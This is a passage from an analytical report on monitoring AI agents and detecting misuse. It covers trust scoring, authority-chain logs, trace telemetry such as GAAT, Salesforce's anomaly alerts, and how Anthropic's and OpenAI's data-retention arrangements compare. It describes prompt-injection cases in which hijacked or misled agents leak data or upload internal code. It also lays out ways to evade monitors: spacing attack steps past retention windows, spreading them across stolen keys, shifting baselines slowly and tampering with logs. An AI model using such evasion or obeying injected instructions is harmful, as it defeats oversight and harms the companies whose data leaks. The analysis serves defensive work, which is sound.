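*KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) presents an open-source system that also tracks how far a company should trust each participant. It scores people, agents and automated accounts in the same way. When one agent calls another and the second misbehaves, KYA lowers the trust placed in the first. It also gives a worse risk score in advance to an agent that relies on risky helpers.

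Quadri designed this for attacks in which a compromised agent exerts influence through another agent with a clean record. His example is a bank where a loan agent coordinates other agents that verify documents, screen applicants against sanctions lists and review risk. A malicious document could take over the agent that reads it and, through that agent, influence the loan agent. A monitor that checked only the loan agent's own behaviour might detect nothing wrong.

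This can also penalise an agent for making many calls. A loan agent that calls the document agent 10,000 times a day will probably collect more penalties than one that calls it ten times, even if both use it equally well. A company would therefore need to consider the number of calls before restricting an agent.

KYA also hashes each agent's definition, including its instructions, model and tools, to detect changes after approval. Customers can tighten the platform's default rules but not loosen them. KYA detected 89% of 1,200 attack attempts generated by the testing tools PyRIT and Garak. The usefulness of that detection rate to a company depends on how often KYA also flags ordinary work.

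KYA protects its log with HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Unlike a signature, an HMAC uses the same key to write a record and to check it, so anyone who can verify the log can also forge it. Quadri lists a compromised operator who alters old records among the threats the log should detect. But he also assumes that a trusted operator holds the key, and an operator with the key could rewrite the records and recalculate the chain. He acknowledges that only the operator can verify records in the first version, and describes outside notarisation as a later upgrade.

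### Warning signs in a chain

A record that gives a delegate a wider scope than its parent had is the clearest warning sign, since a correctly built system should never produce one. The check is an exact comparison of the two scopes, so it avoids most of the uncertainty of a classifier. A false alarm usually comes from a mistake in the settings or in translating scope names between services, which the company should fix anyway.

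A missing parent record is more ambiguous. It could mean that an agent acted without authority or that an attacker deleted the record, but logging systems also lose data. If a company wrote a million records a day and lost 1 in 10,000 at random, about 100 records a day would point to a missing parent. Some parent records may arrive late, so the company could wait an hour before raising an alert, unless the action moves money or changes someone's access.

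An approval can be genuine and still not cover the action. If an employee approved one payment at 9:00 and ten payments are logged under that approval, nine of them may be fraudulent. To detect this, the log has to record how many times an agent may use an approval, and for what. An agent that repeats a request after a network failure can look as if it is using the approval twice, so each payment also needs its own number. Expired approvals are easier to check, but if two computers' clocks differ by a few seconds, an action close to the deadline can appear on time by one clock and late by the other.

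An unusually deep chain is the weakest of these signs. A task that normally involves two agents but has passed through nine may be stuck in a loop, or someone may be trying to hide where it began. But under token exchange, an agent that exchanges its token twice can appear in the chain twice, and a monitor that counts names without merging repeats will then overestimate how many agents took part.

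The company that issued the permissions is usually best placed to run these checks, because the model provider does not normally receive the tokens that the agent presents to a database.

### A valid chain with a harmful purpose

Every record in the payment example could be genuine even if the employee were planning a fraud. She might use the report to find a supplier that receives large payments on the same day each month, and send the company a fake invoice in that supplier's name. Her permission covered reading payments and writing a report, and her agents did nothing else. An authority chain records what someone allowed, but not what they intended to do with the result.

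Someone else may also misdirect an honest person's agent. Suppose a supplier who will receive a copy of the report hides an instruction in a payment description, telling the query agent to include other suppliers' bank details in the report. The agent could follow it without exceeding its permission to read October's payments. Biometric Update reports that NIST sees no single remedy for this kind of trick, in which an agent misuses authority it legitimately holds. Zhou's system records such attacks in enough detail to trace them afterwards but does not prevent them.

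Some permissions are also so broad that staying within them is little evidence of proper use. An agent with permission to run code can do almost anything its computer allows. Zhou acknowledges that a certificate can correctly state that an agent may run code without indicating what code it will run.

GTG-1002 could have kept signed records of its operators' approvals and its agents' tasks, and these would have passed every check described above. The targets had not agreed to the attacks, but an authority chain that starts with the attacker does not require their consent.

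For security testing, a provider could ask for a separate record in which the target's owner permits testing of specific addresses until a set date. An attacker could write such a record in the name of an invented company, so the provider would also have to check that the signer controls those addresses. Website owners already prove control of a domain when they obtain a security certificate, and similar methods might work here. These methods would be harder to apply when the owner rents servers from a cloud company, which may have its own rules about testing.

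## Monitoring agents inside a company

A company that runs agents can judge their purpose better than the model provider can. When the accounts employee's query agent reads October's payments, her employer can check whether a report is due, which team owns the agent and what the database returned. But unlike the provider, the company can't compare its traffic with that of other customers.

### What a trace records

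Many companies already use OpenTelemetry's format to log ordinary software. In this format, a trace records one job as a set of spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start and end times and a parent field like the one in the payment records. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents add standard names for details such as the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens, so a company can search the records of agents from several suppliers in the same way.

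A trace shows what happened and in what order, but not the company's rules about what should happen. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that ordinary traces log prompts and tool calls, but not what the scaffold changes when it moves information between the prompt, the agent's memory and the outside world.

Suppose the employee tells her agent not to contact suppliers. When the conversation gets long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that leaves out her instruction. If the agent then emails a supplier, an investigator could easily conclude that the agent was hijacked, when the bad summary was the cause. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

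Shah and Kathrotia propose that the scaffold write a record whenever it moves information. For a summary, the record would list the constraints that were kept and dropped. A company could store these records as spans in its existing tracing system. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, Shah and Kathrotia report, the records showed violations that did not appear in logs of tool calls, though they were testing their own design.

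### Following data from one agent to the next

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes GAAT, a system that checks traces against a company's rules while the agents are still running. GAAT labels each OpenTelemetry span with the type of data, its sensitivity and the jurisdiction that applies. It also records the data's lineage, meaning the chain of agents that have handled it.

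The paper's main example is a rule that Europeans' personal data must stay in the EU. An order agent passes a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which forwards them to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first transfer finds nothing wrong because the data hasn't left the EU. A check on the second detects that data is going to the United States, but not that it came from a European customer. GAAT compares the whole path with the rule and finds the violation.

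GAAT can respond in five ways: allow the action, send an alert, flag the action, redirect it or quarantine the agent. Quarantine cancels the agent's access to tools and cuts its network connections. When Pathak and Jain replaced the five responses with only "allow" and "deny", the share of legitimate operations that GAAT wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it had to block borderline cases.

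GAAT also looks for missing records, which a hash chain can't reveal if the software never wrote them. It learns the usual order of each agent's records from about 8,000 normal traces and raises an alert when a new sequence is too unlikely. For example, an order agent normally validates an order before routing it, so a missing validation record would make the sequence less likely. This method caught 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for a simple count of records. Pathak and Jain set the alert threshold so that about one in twenty of the normal training sequences fell below it. If the same share of normal sequences fell below it in use, a busy company would get too many false alerts to investigate each one.

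### The 99.7% result

Pathak and Jain measured how well GAAT worked by its violation prevention rate:

violations blocked before the operation finished / violations that the researchers inserted

They tested GAAT and four other systems on the same 5,000 synthetic flows from a five-agent online shop. Of these flows, 250 contained a deliberate violation. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

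| System | Prevention rate | Violations blocked, of 250 | Legitimate flows wrongly acted on, of 4,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAT | 98.3% | 246 | 43 |
| Central gateway that checks every request | 89.4% | 224 | 86 |
| Checks at each agent, in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 197 | 200 |
| Access rules written in AWS's Cedar language | 76.8% | 192 | 119 |
| OpenTelemetry with a dashboard | 27.1% | 68 | 0 |

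Pathak and Jain consider another figure, 99.7%, more representative of real use. It comes from a separate set of 12,000 traces recorded over 48 hours. The other systems did not run on that set, so 98.3% is the fair figure to compare with the gateway's 89.4% and the dashboard's 27.1%.

The 99.7% is also doubtful as a prevention rate. Pathak and Jain inserted no violations into these traces, so the formula doesn't fit. They report about 37 failures, which is 0.3% of the 12,000 traces, so they seem to have divided by all the traces, including any without a violation. If 5% of the traces contained a violation, as in the synthetic test, there would have been 600 violations, and GAAT would have prevented about 94% of them.

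The dashboard scored low partly because the measure counts only violations stopped in time. It took about 15 seconds to detect a violation and couldn't block one automatically. It might still have revealed many of the violations it didn't stop, which would help an investigator afterwards. The other four systems also had no access to GAAT's lineage data, so the test is good evidence that lineage helps with this kind of rule, but weaker evidence that GAAT is better built than its competitors.

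The inserted violations came in only four types: missing consent, biased results, data in the wrong jurisdiction and unauthorised access. All followed known patterns, and Pathak and Jain acknowledge they don't know how GAAT would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The test did not cover hacking campaigns, fraud or the copying of a model.

Violations were also far more common in the test than they are likely to be in a real company. According to the paper, a company with 50 agents can have over 10,000 interactions between them an hour. If GAAT wrongly acted on 0.9% of those, it would interrupt legitimate work about 90 times an hour. In a separate test in the paper, the false-positive rate was 0.14%, which would still mean about 14 interruptions an hour.

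### Salesforce's thirty alerts a day

Salesforce monitors a much larger system, Agentforce, the platform on which its customers build their own agents. Two Salesforce data scientists, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), described the monitoring in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at an AI security conference in March 2026. A detailed summary of the talk's transcript, also called *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), reports that the platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents, and that the monitor produces fewer than 30 alerts.

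Salesforce treats prompts as customer data and doesn't read them to monitor agents. Its monitor uses records of what each agent did, such as how often it queried the database, how much data it read and whether it opened fields that agents rarely use. It compares each session with the normal behaviour of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. A sales agent that usually reads 20 customer records and suddenly reads 4,000 would depart from its normal behaviour, even if the user had permission to see every record.

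The team could not make the comparison at first because Salesforce's logs did not link actions to both a user and an agent. The team also built a score for the complexity of database queries, expecting data thieves to write complicated ones. They abandoned it because the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better.

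Fewer than 30 alerts a day means fewer than 30 false alarms a day, which a small team can investigate. But the alert count doesn't measure how much misuse the monitor missed, and it partly reflects how many alerts Salesforce tuned the detector to produce. Thirty alerts could include every case of misuse if the platform had 10 cases a day, but at most 3% of them if it had 1,000. At the time of the talk, Salesforce was still working on a system for scoring whether past alerts had been correct.

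The baseline can hide misuse. Salesforce expects alerts about a new agent to be unreliable for about its first 14 days. If an agent has been leaking data since its first day, the leak may become part of its baseline. Because every session updates the baseline, an attacker could also shift it by slowly increasing the amount of data an agent reads.

Salesforce's pilot monitor ran in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to detect something. Salesforce planned to score sessions as they happened and automatically shut down the most extreme ones, but only after testers had attacked the system. GAAT had a median response time of 127 milliseconds, but it handled only five agents in a laboratory, while Salesforce had to monitor thousands of agents that the company hadn't designed.

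### Harm through an approved site

An agent can do serious harm without breaking any access rule. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a security test that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, ran on a business whose internal AI assistant managed its code. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002's operators had told Claude, and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub account they controlled. The assistant uploaded sensitive internal code to that account.

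The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so a rule that checked only the website would have allowed the upload. To detect it, the record would have to include the account that received the code. It could also include a hash of the access token, which the company could compare with the tokens it had issued. Neither check requires the text of the conversation, but an investigator would need that text to learn how the testers persuaded the assistant.

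The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends watching for suspicious sequences of tools, such as an agent reading a database and immediately calling an outside service. That rule alone would flag a shipping agent every time it looked up an address and booked a courier. With labels like GAAT's, the company could make the rule more precise by raising an alert only when sensitive data goes to an account it doesn't recognise.

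The amount of data or code can also be a warning. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a real intrusion in which an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned, and the attacker then spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. Few developers work on 100 repositories in one session, so a baseline might have revealed the attack even though it began in a genuine employee's session. The GitHub test would be harder to detect this way if the assistant regularly copied many repositories for its job.

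### A $50,000 bill without an attacker

Help Net Security also describes another Mandiant case, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that the agent belonged to a financial-services company and had come across an empty value in a ledger. When the tool it used to format the record failed, the agent kept trying to fix the problem.

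The agent made more than four calls a second, similar to GTG-1002's peak rate. Its bill also looked like the result of a theft. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case in which someone using stolen keys made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. A provider would have good reason to suspect an attack in both cases from the rate and the cost alone.

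The company can often tell whether extra calls come from a stolen key or a faulty agent by comparing the provider's bill with its own traces. If the calls appear on the bill but not in the traces, someone outside may be using a stolen key. If they also appear in the traces, one of the company's own agents made them. In the accounting case, the traces could have shown the same tool failing repeatedly.

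Even then, the company can't rule out an attacker. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a test in which the security company Forcepoint gave a research agent a poisoned source that kept suggesting more topics to look up. The agent made 500 tool calls, the most the simulation allowed. In a trace without content, this would look much like an agent doing ordinary work on a long list, so an investigator would have to read what the source returned.

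A limit on calls stops both kinds of loop without anyone working out the cause. With a call budget and an automatic cut-off, Forcepoint's agent stopped after one call. The right limit depends on the agent's job, which the company knows better than the provider does. When costs grow fast, a limit is also much more useful than a monitor that runs overnight. If the accounting agent had continued at the same rate for 12 hours, it would have cost about $600,000.

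### Storing full text or only labels

A company has to decide how much of each exchange to keep. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as hashes computed with a secret key. The records would also carry labels showing where each piece of text came from, how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. The full text would go into a separate store that is encrypted or accessible to few people.

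Trust labels can become less useful when a scaffold summarizes messages. If it merges twenty messages into one summary and gives the summary the lowest trust level among them, a single web page can make the whole summary untrusted. If it drops the labels, a later check can't detect that part of the summary came from an untrusted source.

The amount of storage depends heavily on how a company saves the text, because a scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose that the fixed instructions and tool list take up *F* kilobytes and that each step adds *s* kilobytes. Saving every request in full for a task with *n* steps takes

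*nF* + *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes.

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. If *F* is 20, *s* is 4 and *n* is 40, the total is 800 + 3,280 = 4,080 kilobytes. Saving each piece of text only once takes 20 + 40 × 4 = 180 kilobytes. A record with only identifiers, hashes and labels might take 1 kilobyte per step, which is four times the size of Zhou's records, and 40 kilobytes for the whole task.

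If each of the 10,000 hourly interactions in Pathak and Jain's 50-agent company is one step and the agents work around the clock, they complete 240,000 steps a day, or 6,000 forty-step tasks.

| What the company saves | One task | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | 4.1 MB | 24 GB | 8.9 TB |
| Each piece of text once | 180 kB | 1.1 GB | 394 GB |
| Identifiers, hashes and labels | 40 kB | 0.24 GB | 88 GB |

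The sizes of the texts and records are assumptions, and records of agents that read long documents or screenshots would take up much more space. But even the largest yearly total in the table fits on one large hard drive. For a company of this size, the harm a leak could do is a stronger reason than storage space to avoid keeping full text, because prompts and tool outputs can contain customer data, passwords and keys.

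A company could keep the small records for every task and the full text only for suspicious ones, but it would have to hold all the text until its detector had time to raise an alert. With a detector as slow as Salesforce's, that means at least a day. Text that ends up in an agent's long-term memory needs to be kept longer. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original conversation for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator who finds a malicious instruction in the memory can trace where it came from.

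## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its alternatives

A company that runs agents can set its own rules for keeping prompts and outputs, but a model provider's rules apply to thousands of customers at once, including banks and law firms that have promised clients to keep their data from outsiders. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days whenever anyone used its most capable models. By the end of November, it had changed where they could be stored but had kept the same minimum retention period.

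### From a fixed rule to customers' own storage

On 9 June, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models", its term for models that would do more harm than earlier ones if misused. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* said the company would keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer. The rule also applied on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* added that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements and that Anthropic would log any human access to the data.

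Most users noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept the text of consumer accounts. The rule affected only organisations with ZDR. They could keep ZDR for older models, but a workspace (a separately managed part of a customer's account) could not have ZDR if it had access to a Covered Model.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. In the same report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes companies complaining that they could hardly use the best models with sensitive information.

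OpenAI chose not to adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests without OpenAI's staff seeing the text. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, twelve weeks after its retention rule took effect. It also gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable until EFS was ready.

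Some headlines overstated the change by saying that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers who use EFS must still keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

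Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. By then, the November version of its *Covered Models* also listed Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The temporary ZDR arrangement was still available for customers' internal business applications. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its documentation now cites an appendix to that paper.

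### Five steps in 40 days

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their systems by pointing to misuse that becomes visible only across several exchanges. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument for Anthropic. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder.

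Anthropic has also cited an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent kept stolen credentials from one session and reused them in another. A provider can notice that reuse only if it still has the records of the earlier session.

A 30-day retention window helps less when an attacker works slowly. If an attacker takes five linked steps, ten days apart, and the provider deletes each record once it is more than 30 days old, the record of the first step will be gone by the time of the fifth.

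| Day | New step | Steps still on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Study flaws in a company's remote-login software | 1 |
| 10 | Ask which security tools would notice an intruder | 1, 2 |
| 20 | Write a script that tries stolen passwords | 1, 2, 3 |
| 30 | Search a customer database | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 40 | Compress the results and move them out | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The provider never has records of all five steps at once. To cover *n* steps spaced *d* days apart, it must keep each record for (*n* − 1) × *d* days, which is 40 days in this case.

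The missing step can greatly lower the estimated probability of misuse. Assume again that 1 account in 100,000 is misusing the service, and that each step is 20 times as likely from an attacker as from a legitimate customer. If the steps are independent, all five raise the odds of misuse to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Four steps raise them to only 1.6 to 1, or 62%. A provider that keeps no records sees one step at a time, so the odds never exceed 1 to 5,000.

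However, the exception for safety investigations could solve the problem in this case. On day 30 the provider has four steps and a 62% suspicion, which is too weak for a ban but ample reason to open an investigation. It can then keep the first step past its deletion date and still have it on day 40. The retention window therefore only has to be long enough to raise suspicion, not to cover the whole attack.

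An attacker who waits 20 days between steps avoids an investigation, because the provider never holds more than two steps and the odds never pass 1 to 250. With gaps of more than 30 days, the provider holds one step at a time and is no better off than under ZDR. But waiting is also risky for the attacker, because a company may change a stolen password or fix the flaw he planned to use.

Thirty days of records would have covered several of the campaigns described earlier. At most 24 days passed between GTG-1002's first confirmed attack and the end of Anthropic's investigation, and the thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks. Alibaba's copying between April and June lasted 45 days, but the provider had plenty of evidence of it on any single day.

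A provider can also keep a smaller record for longer than it keeps the text. If it stores only a classifier's score for each step, it can still take the first step into account on day 40. This helps only if the step looked suspicious by itself, because the classifier scored it before any later step that might make it suspicious. To catch some of the cases this misses, the provider could store keyed hashes of server addresses and passwords, and match them against later activity even after deleting the conversation.

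### Misuse behind a ZDR agreement

Since Anthropic already kept other customers' text, the June rule could only help detect misuse that came through ZDR customers. Most attacks in Anthropic's reports are therefore weak evidence for the rule, unless the attackers had access to a ZDR account. Anthropic caught GTG-1002, for example, before the rule existed.

An attacker might get such access in two ways, one of which is to steal it. Anthropic says that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that it finds such misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Comparing traffic with a customer's normal habits mostly requires metadata, which the provider still has under ZDR, but the subject of the work often reveals the thief.

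The other way is to go through a company that has ZDR. According to Anthropic's September threat report, the platform for life scientists in unsupported regions reached Claude this way, and its developer routed the riskier biology requests to another model.

With 30 days of text, Anthropic could have looked for institutions and languages that were unusual among the ZDR service's customers. It could have compared the platform's fixed instructions with those of accounts it had already banned, which would have helped because the operator regained access within days of a ban. It might also have noticed research projects in which a scientist discussed an experiment's preparation and results but never the experiment itself.

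If the routing worked as the developer intended, retention would not have revealed the requests that concerned Anthropic most, because those went to the other model. Anthropic would have held a month of mostly acceptable biology questions. It did learn how the routing worked despite ZDR.

### Clio and the study of usage in aggregate

Clio, an earlier system that Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns without having staff read conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, and software groups the summaries by meaning. Claude then gives each group a title and a description that leaves out private details, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a very small group could identify someone.

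Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the network as a whole did.

The minimum group size also makes Clio a poor tool for finding one careful attacker. The attacker's five steps would either fall into large groups of similar legitimate requests or form a group too small to appear. Clio groups conversations by subject and does not put one user's steps in order. Anthropic also excluded ZDR customers from Clio, so Clio could not have replaced the June rule.

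Summaries can still reduce how much text a provider has to keep. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes a later Anthropic method, hierarchical summarisation, which combines summaries of individual interactions to find large-scale harm such as influence operations. A provider could delete a conversation and keep its summary, but the summary might omit details that later turn out to matter.

### How EFS and PSP work

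With EFS, the customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and encrypts it with its own keys. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic transfers each prompt and output there and promptly deletes its temporary copy. Software then examines a rolling window of this text for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans".

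If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the transcripts involved, but none of their text. Anthropic gets an alert but can't open the transcripts. The customer's security team reads them and reports back to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the cloud company runs the safeguards on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the data never leaves that company's environment.

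OpenAI's PSP comes in two versions. In the version for ZDR customers, the customer keeps the text in storage it controls. In the other, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI says the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI staff have no copy. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

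| | Anthropic's standard rule | EFS | PSP with ZDR | PSP with Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Customer's storage | OpenAI's systems |
| Who holds the keys | Provider | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| What the provider receives | Prompts and outputs | Alert and monitoring metadata | Category and severity of an alert | Encrypted text, and the category and severity of an alert |
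| Who investigates an alert | Provider | Customer | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal |
| Who pays for storage | Provider | Customer | Presumably the customer | Presumably OpenAI |

Even when the customer holds the keys, outside software still reads the text, because the scanner has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. The customer must give the scanner permission, and can log its access and withdraw it. A provider would presumably stop serving its best models to a customer that withdrew access.

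When OpenAI previewed PSP, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia also pointed out that cases still have to be investigated under ZDR, but the customer has to do it.

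That move can improve the investigation. A bank's security team knows whether it scheduled a security test for Tuesday afternoon, while the provider can only guess. The team's judgement is also a more independent check than a second classifier reading the same text, so it should remove many more false alarms. The number of alerts the teams will have to read is unclear. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives.

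Separate stores make it harder to compare customers. An attacker could spread the five steps over keys stolen from five companies that all use EFS, much as the hacktivist GTG-50029 spread a campaign over several keys. Each company's store would then hold a single step, and each scan would reach odds of 1 to 5,000. To connect the steps, the scanners would have to share data such as hashes of the target's address. Resellers' networks of fake accounts are less of a problem, because they are unlikely to qualify for EFS and their text stays with the provider.

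A provider that keeps only part of the text has a similar problem. OpenAI says that under Private Retention it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. A sample is useful for measuring how often something happens, but bad at preserving a sequence of requests. If the sample were a random 10% and none of the attacker's five steps triggered a flag, OpenAI would have an 8% chance of holding two or more of them and a 1 in 100,000 chance of holding all five.

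### Retention settings on Amazon Bedrock

A customer that uses Fable through Amazon Bedrock is subject to AWS's rules as well as Anthropic's. AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale of settings, and each model has a minimum below which it will not run.

| Setting | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores no prompts or outputs |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own policy and may keep text to detect abuse |
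| `aws_review` | AWS may keep the text, and its staff may review it if the model's developer requires that |
| `provider_data_share` | An older setting that now has the same effect as `aws_review` |

Fable 5 and 5.1 require `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and its staff may read it. Anthropic can't read it, and neither can other developers on Bedrock. If an attacker used Bedrock one week and Anthropic's own API the next, neither company would have the whole sequence.

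The setting limits how much retention a customer allows, but doesn't require any. If a customer chooses `aws_review` and then uses Claude Opus 4.8, which can run under `none`, no text is stored. A request to Fable from an account set to `none` fails with an error. A customer can set a rule for one project or for its whole account in one region, and the project's rule takes priority. It can also require its staff to choose `none`, which prevents the whole company from using Fable unless Anthropic grants it ZDR.

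A rule set in one AWS region does not carry over to another. If AWS sends a request to a different region for processing, it stores the text there. Turning off the `store` option in one of the APIs prevents the customer from retrieving a response later, but AWS can still keep it for safety review.

### When the customer is the attacker

EFS and PSP work best when the customer is a victim. If a thief has stolen the customer's key, an employee is misusing an agent, or an agent has broken into a system on its own, the customer has good reason to investigate properly. If the customer itself is running the attack, the attacker learns from the alert that someone has noticed.

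Anthropic would also receive an alert in that case, but it couldn't read the transcripts, and the attacker could report that the alert was a mistake. Anthropic would have to either believe the report or ban a paying customer based on a category and some metadata. OpenAI says its signal can be enough to decide on enforcement, and that customers who appeal may choose to share the relevant text. A refusal is weak evidence of misuse, because an innocent customer might also refuse, for example to protect a client's legal secrets.

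A dishonest customer could also tamper with the store by deleting the most revealing conversation before the next scan or replacing it with a harmless one. To detect this, the provider could keep a hash of each exchange and have the scanner check the stored text against it, as in the logs of delegated permissions described earlier. A missing or altered conversation would then itself be a warning sign.

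Both companies have kept stronger powers for such cases. Anthropic can change or withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse, and its live classifiers run on all traffic anyway. OpenAI can place a customer under Safety Retention when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which an honest company needs in order to protect its own clients, but an attacker could use the warning to stop or move to another provider.

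OpenAI can make one exception to ZDR without giving notice. It scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps suspected images for manual review.

The main protection against a malicious customer is to be selective about who gets these arrangements. A large bank is unlikely to attack other companies through its own account, and it would be easy to find and sue if it did. The risk grows when an approved company can offer ZDR to its own business customers. Anthropic allows this for certain products built on Claude, under agreed terms, and is working to extend it to more. Each of those products then has to vet its own customers, and the research platform shows how an operator can hide behind a service that has ZDR.

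### The costs of keeping text

The most obvious drawback of the June rule is the risk of a leak. A provider that keeps every customer's text for 30 days has a month of source code, medical questions and business plans in one place. EFS divides this collection by customer, so an intruder who breaks into one store gets only that customer's text. However, the scanning software has permission to read many stores, which makes it an attractive target. Also, not every customer protects its cloud account as well as a large AI company would.

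Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, whose objections went beyond the risk of leaks. Many must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. The June terms offered a log of staff access, but recording who viewed such material does not authorize them to view it. These customers wanted their own trained employees to review any alerts.

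They also objected that a company that starts storing sensitive data with a new vendor may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. With EFS, the text stays with a cloud company that already holds the customer's data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, who says the bank needed these safeguards.

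The invented company in the previous section, with 50 agents, would produce about 24 gigabytes a day if it saved every request in full, or 720 gigabytes over 30 days. Storing that much would cost $14 to $22 a month, assuming a price of two to three cents per gigabyte a month. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and expects the cloud fees to be "immaterial", but customers also pay to read and move the data. If each scan reread all 30 days of data, reading could easily cost more than storage. For most companies, the salaries of the people who investigate Safety Cases will probably be a larger expense than either.

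The rule's largest drawback for Anthropic was that it might lose business customers, who provide most of its revenue. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, while OpenAI was advertising ZDR for its frontier models. Anthropic had named this risk in its August report, so its change of course is weak evidence of whether it still thinks central retention is the safer choice. In announcing EFS, Anthropic repeated the argument for keeping data and presented the new system as a way to satisfy both sides.

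### Hiding requests during processing

Under all these arrangements, the provider's systems still handle readable text while the model answers. OpenAI is testing a further step, Private Inference, which uses confidential computing. The model runs inside an isolated part of the hardware, and the customer can check which controls restrict access to it. Apple handles Siri's cloud requests in a similar way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a few customers had started trying Private Inference. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the price or a launch date.

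If OpenAI can't see a request even while processing it, its misuse classifiers have to run inside the protected area that processes the request. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such technology can improve both safety and privacy, because customers can verify what happens to their data instead of relying on a policy. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

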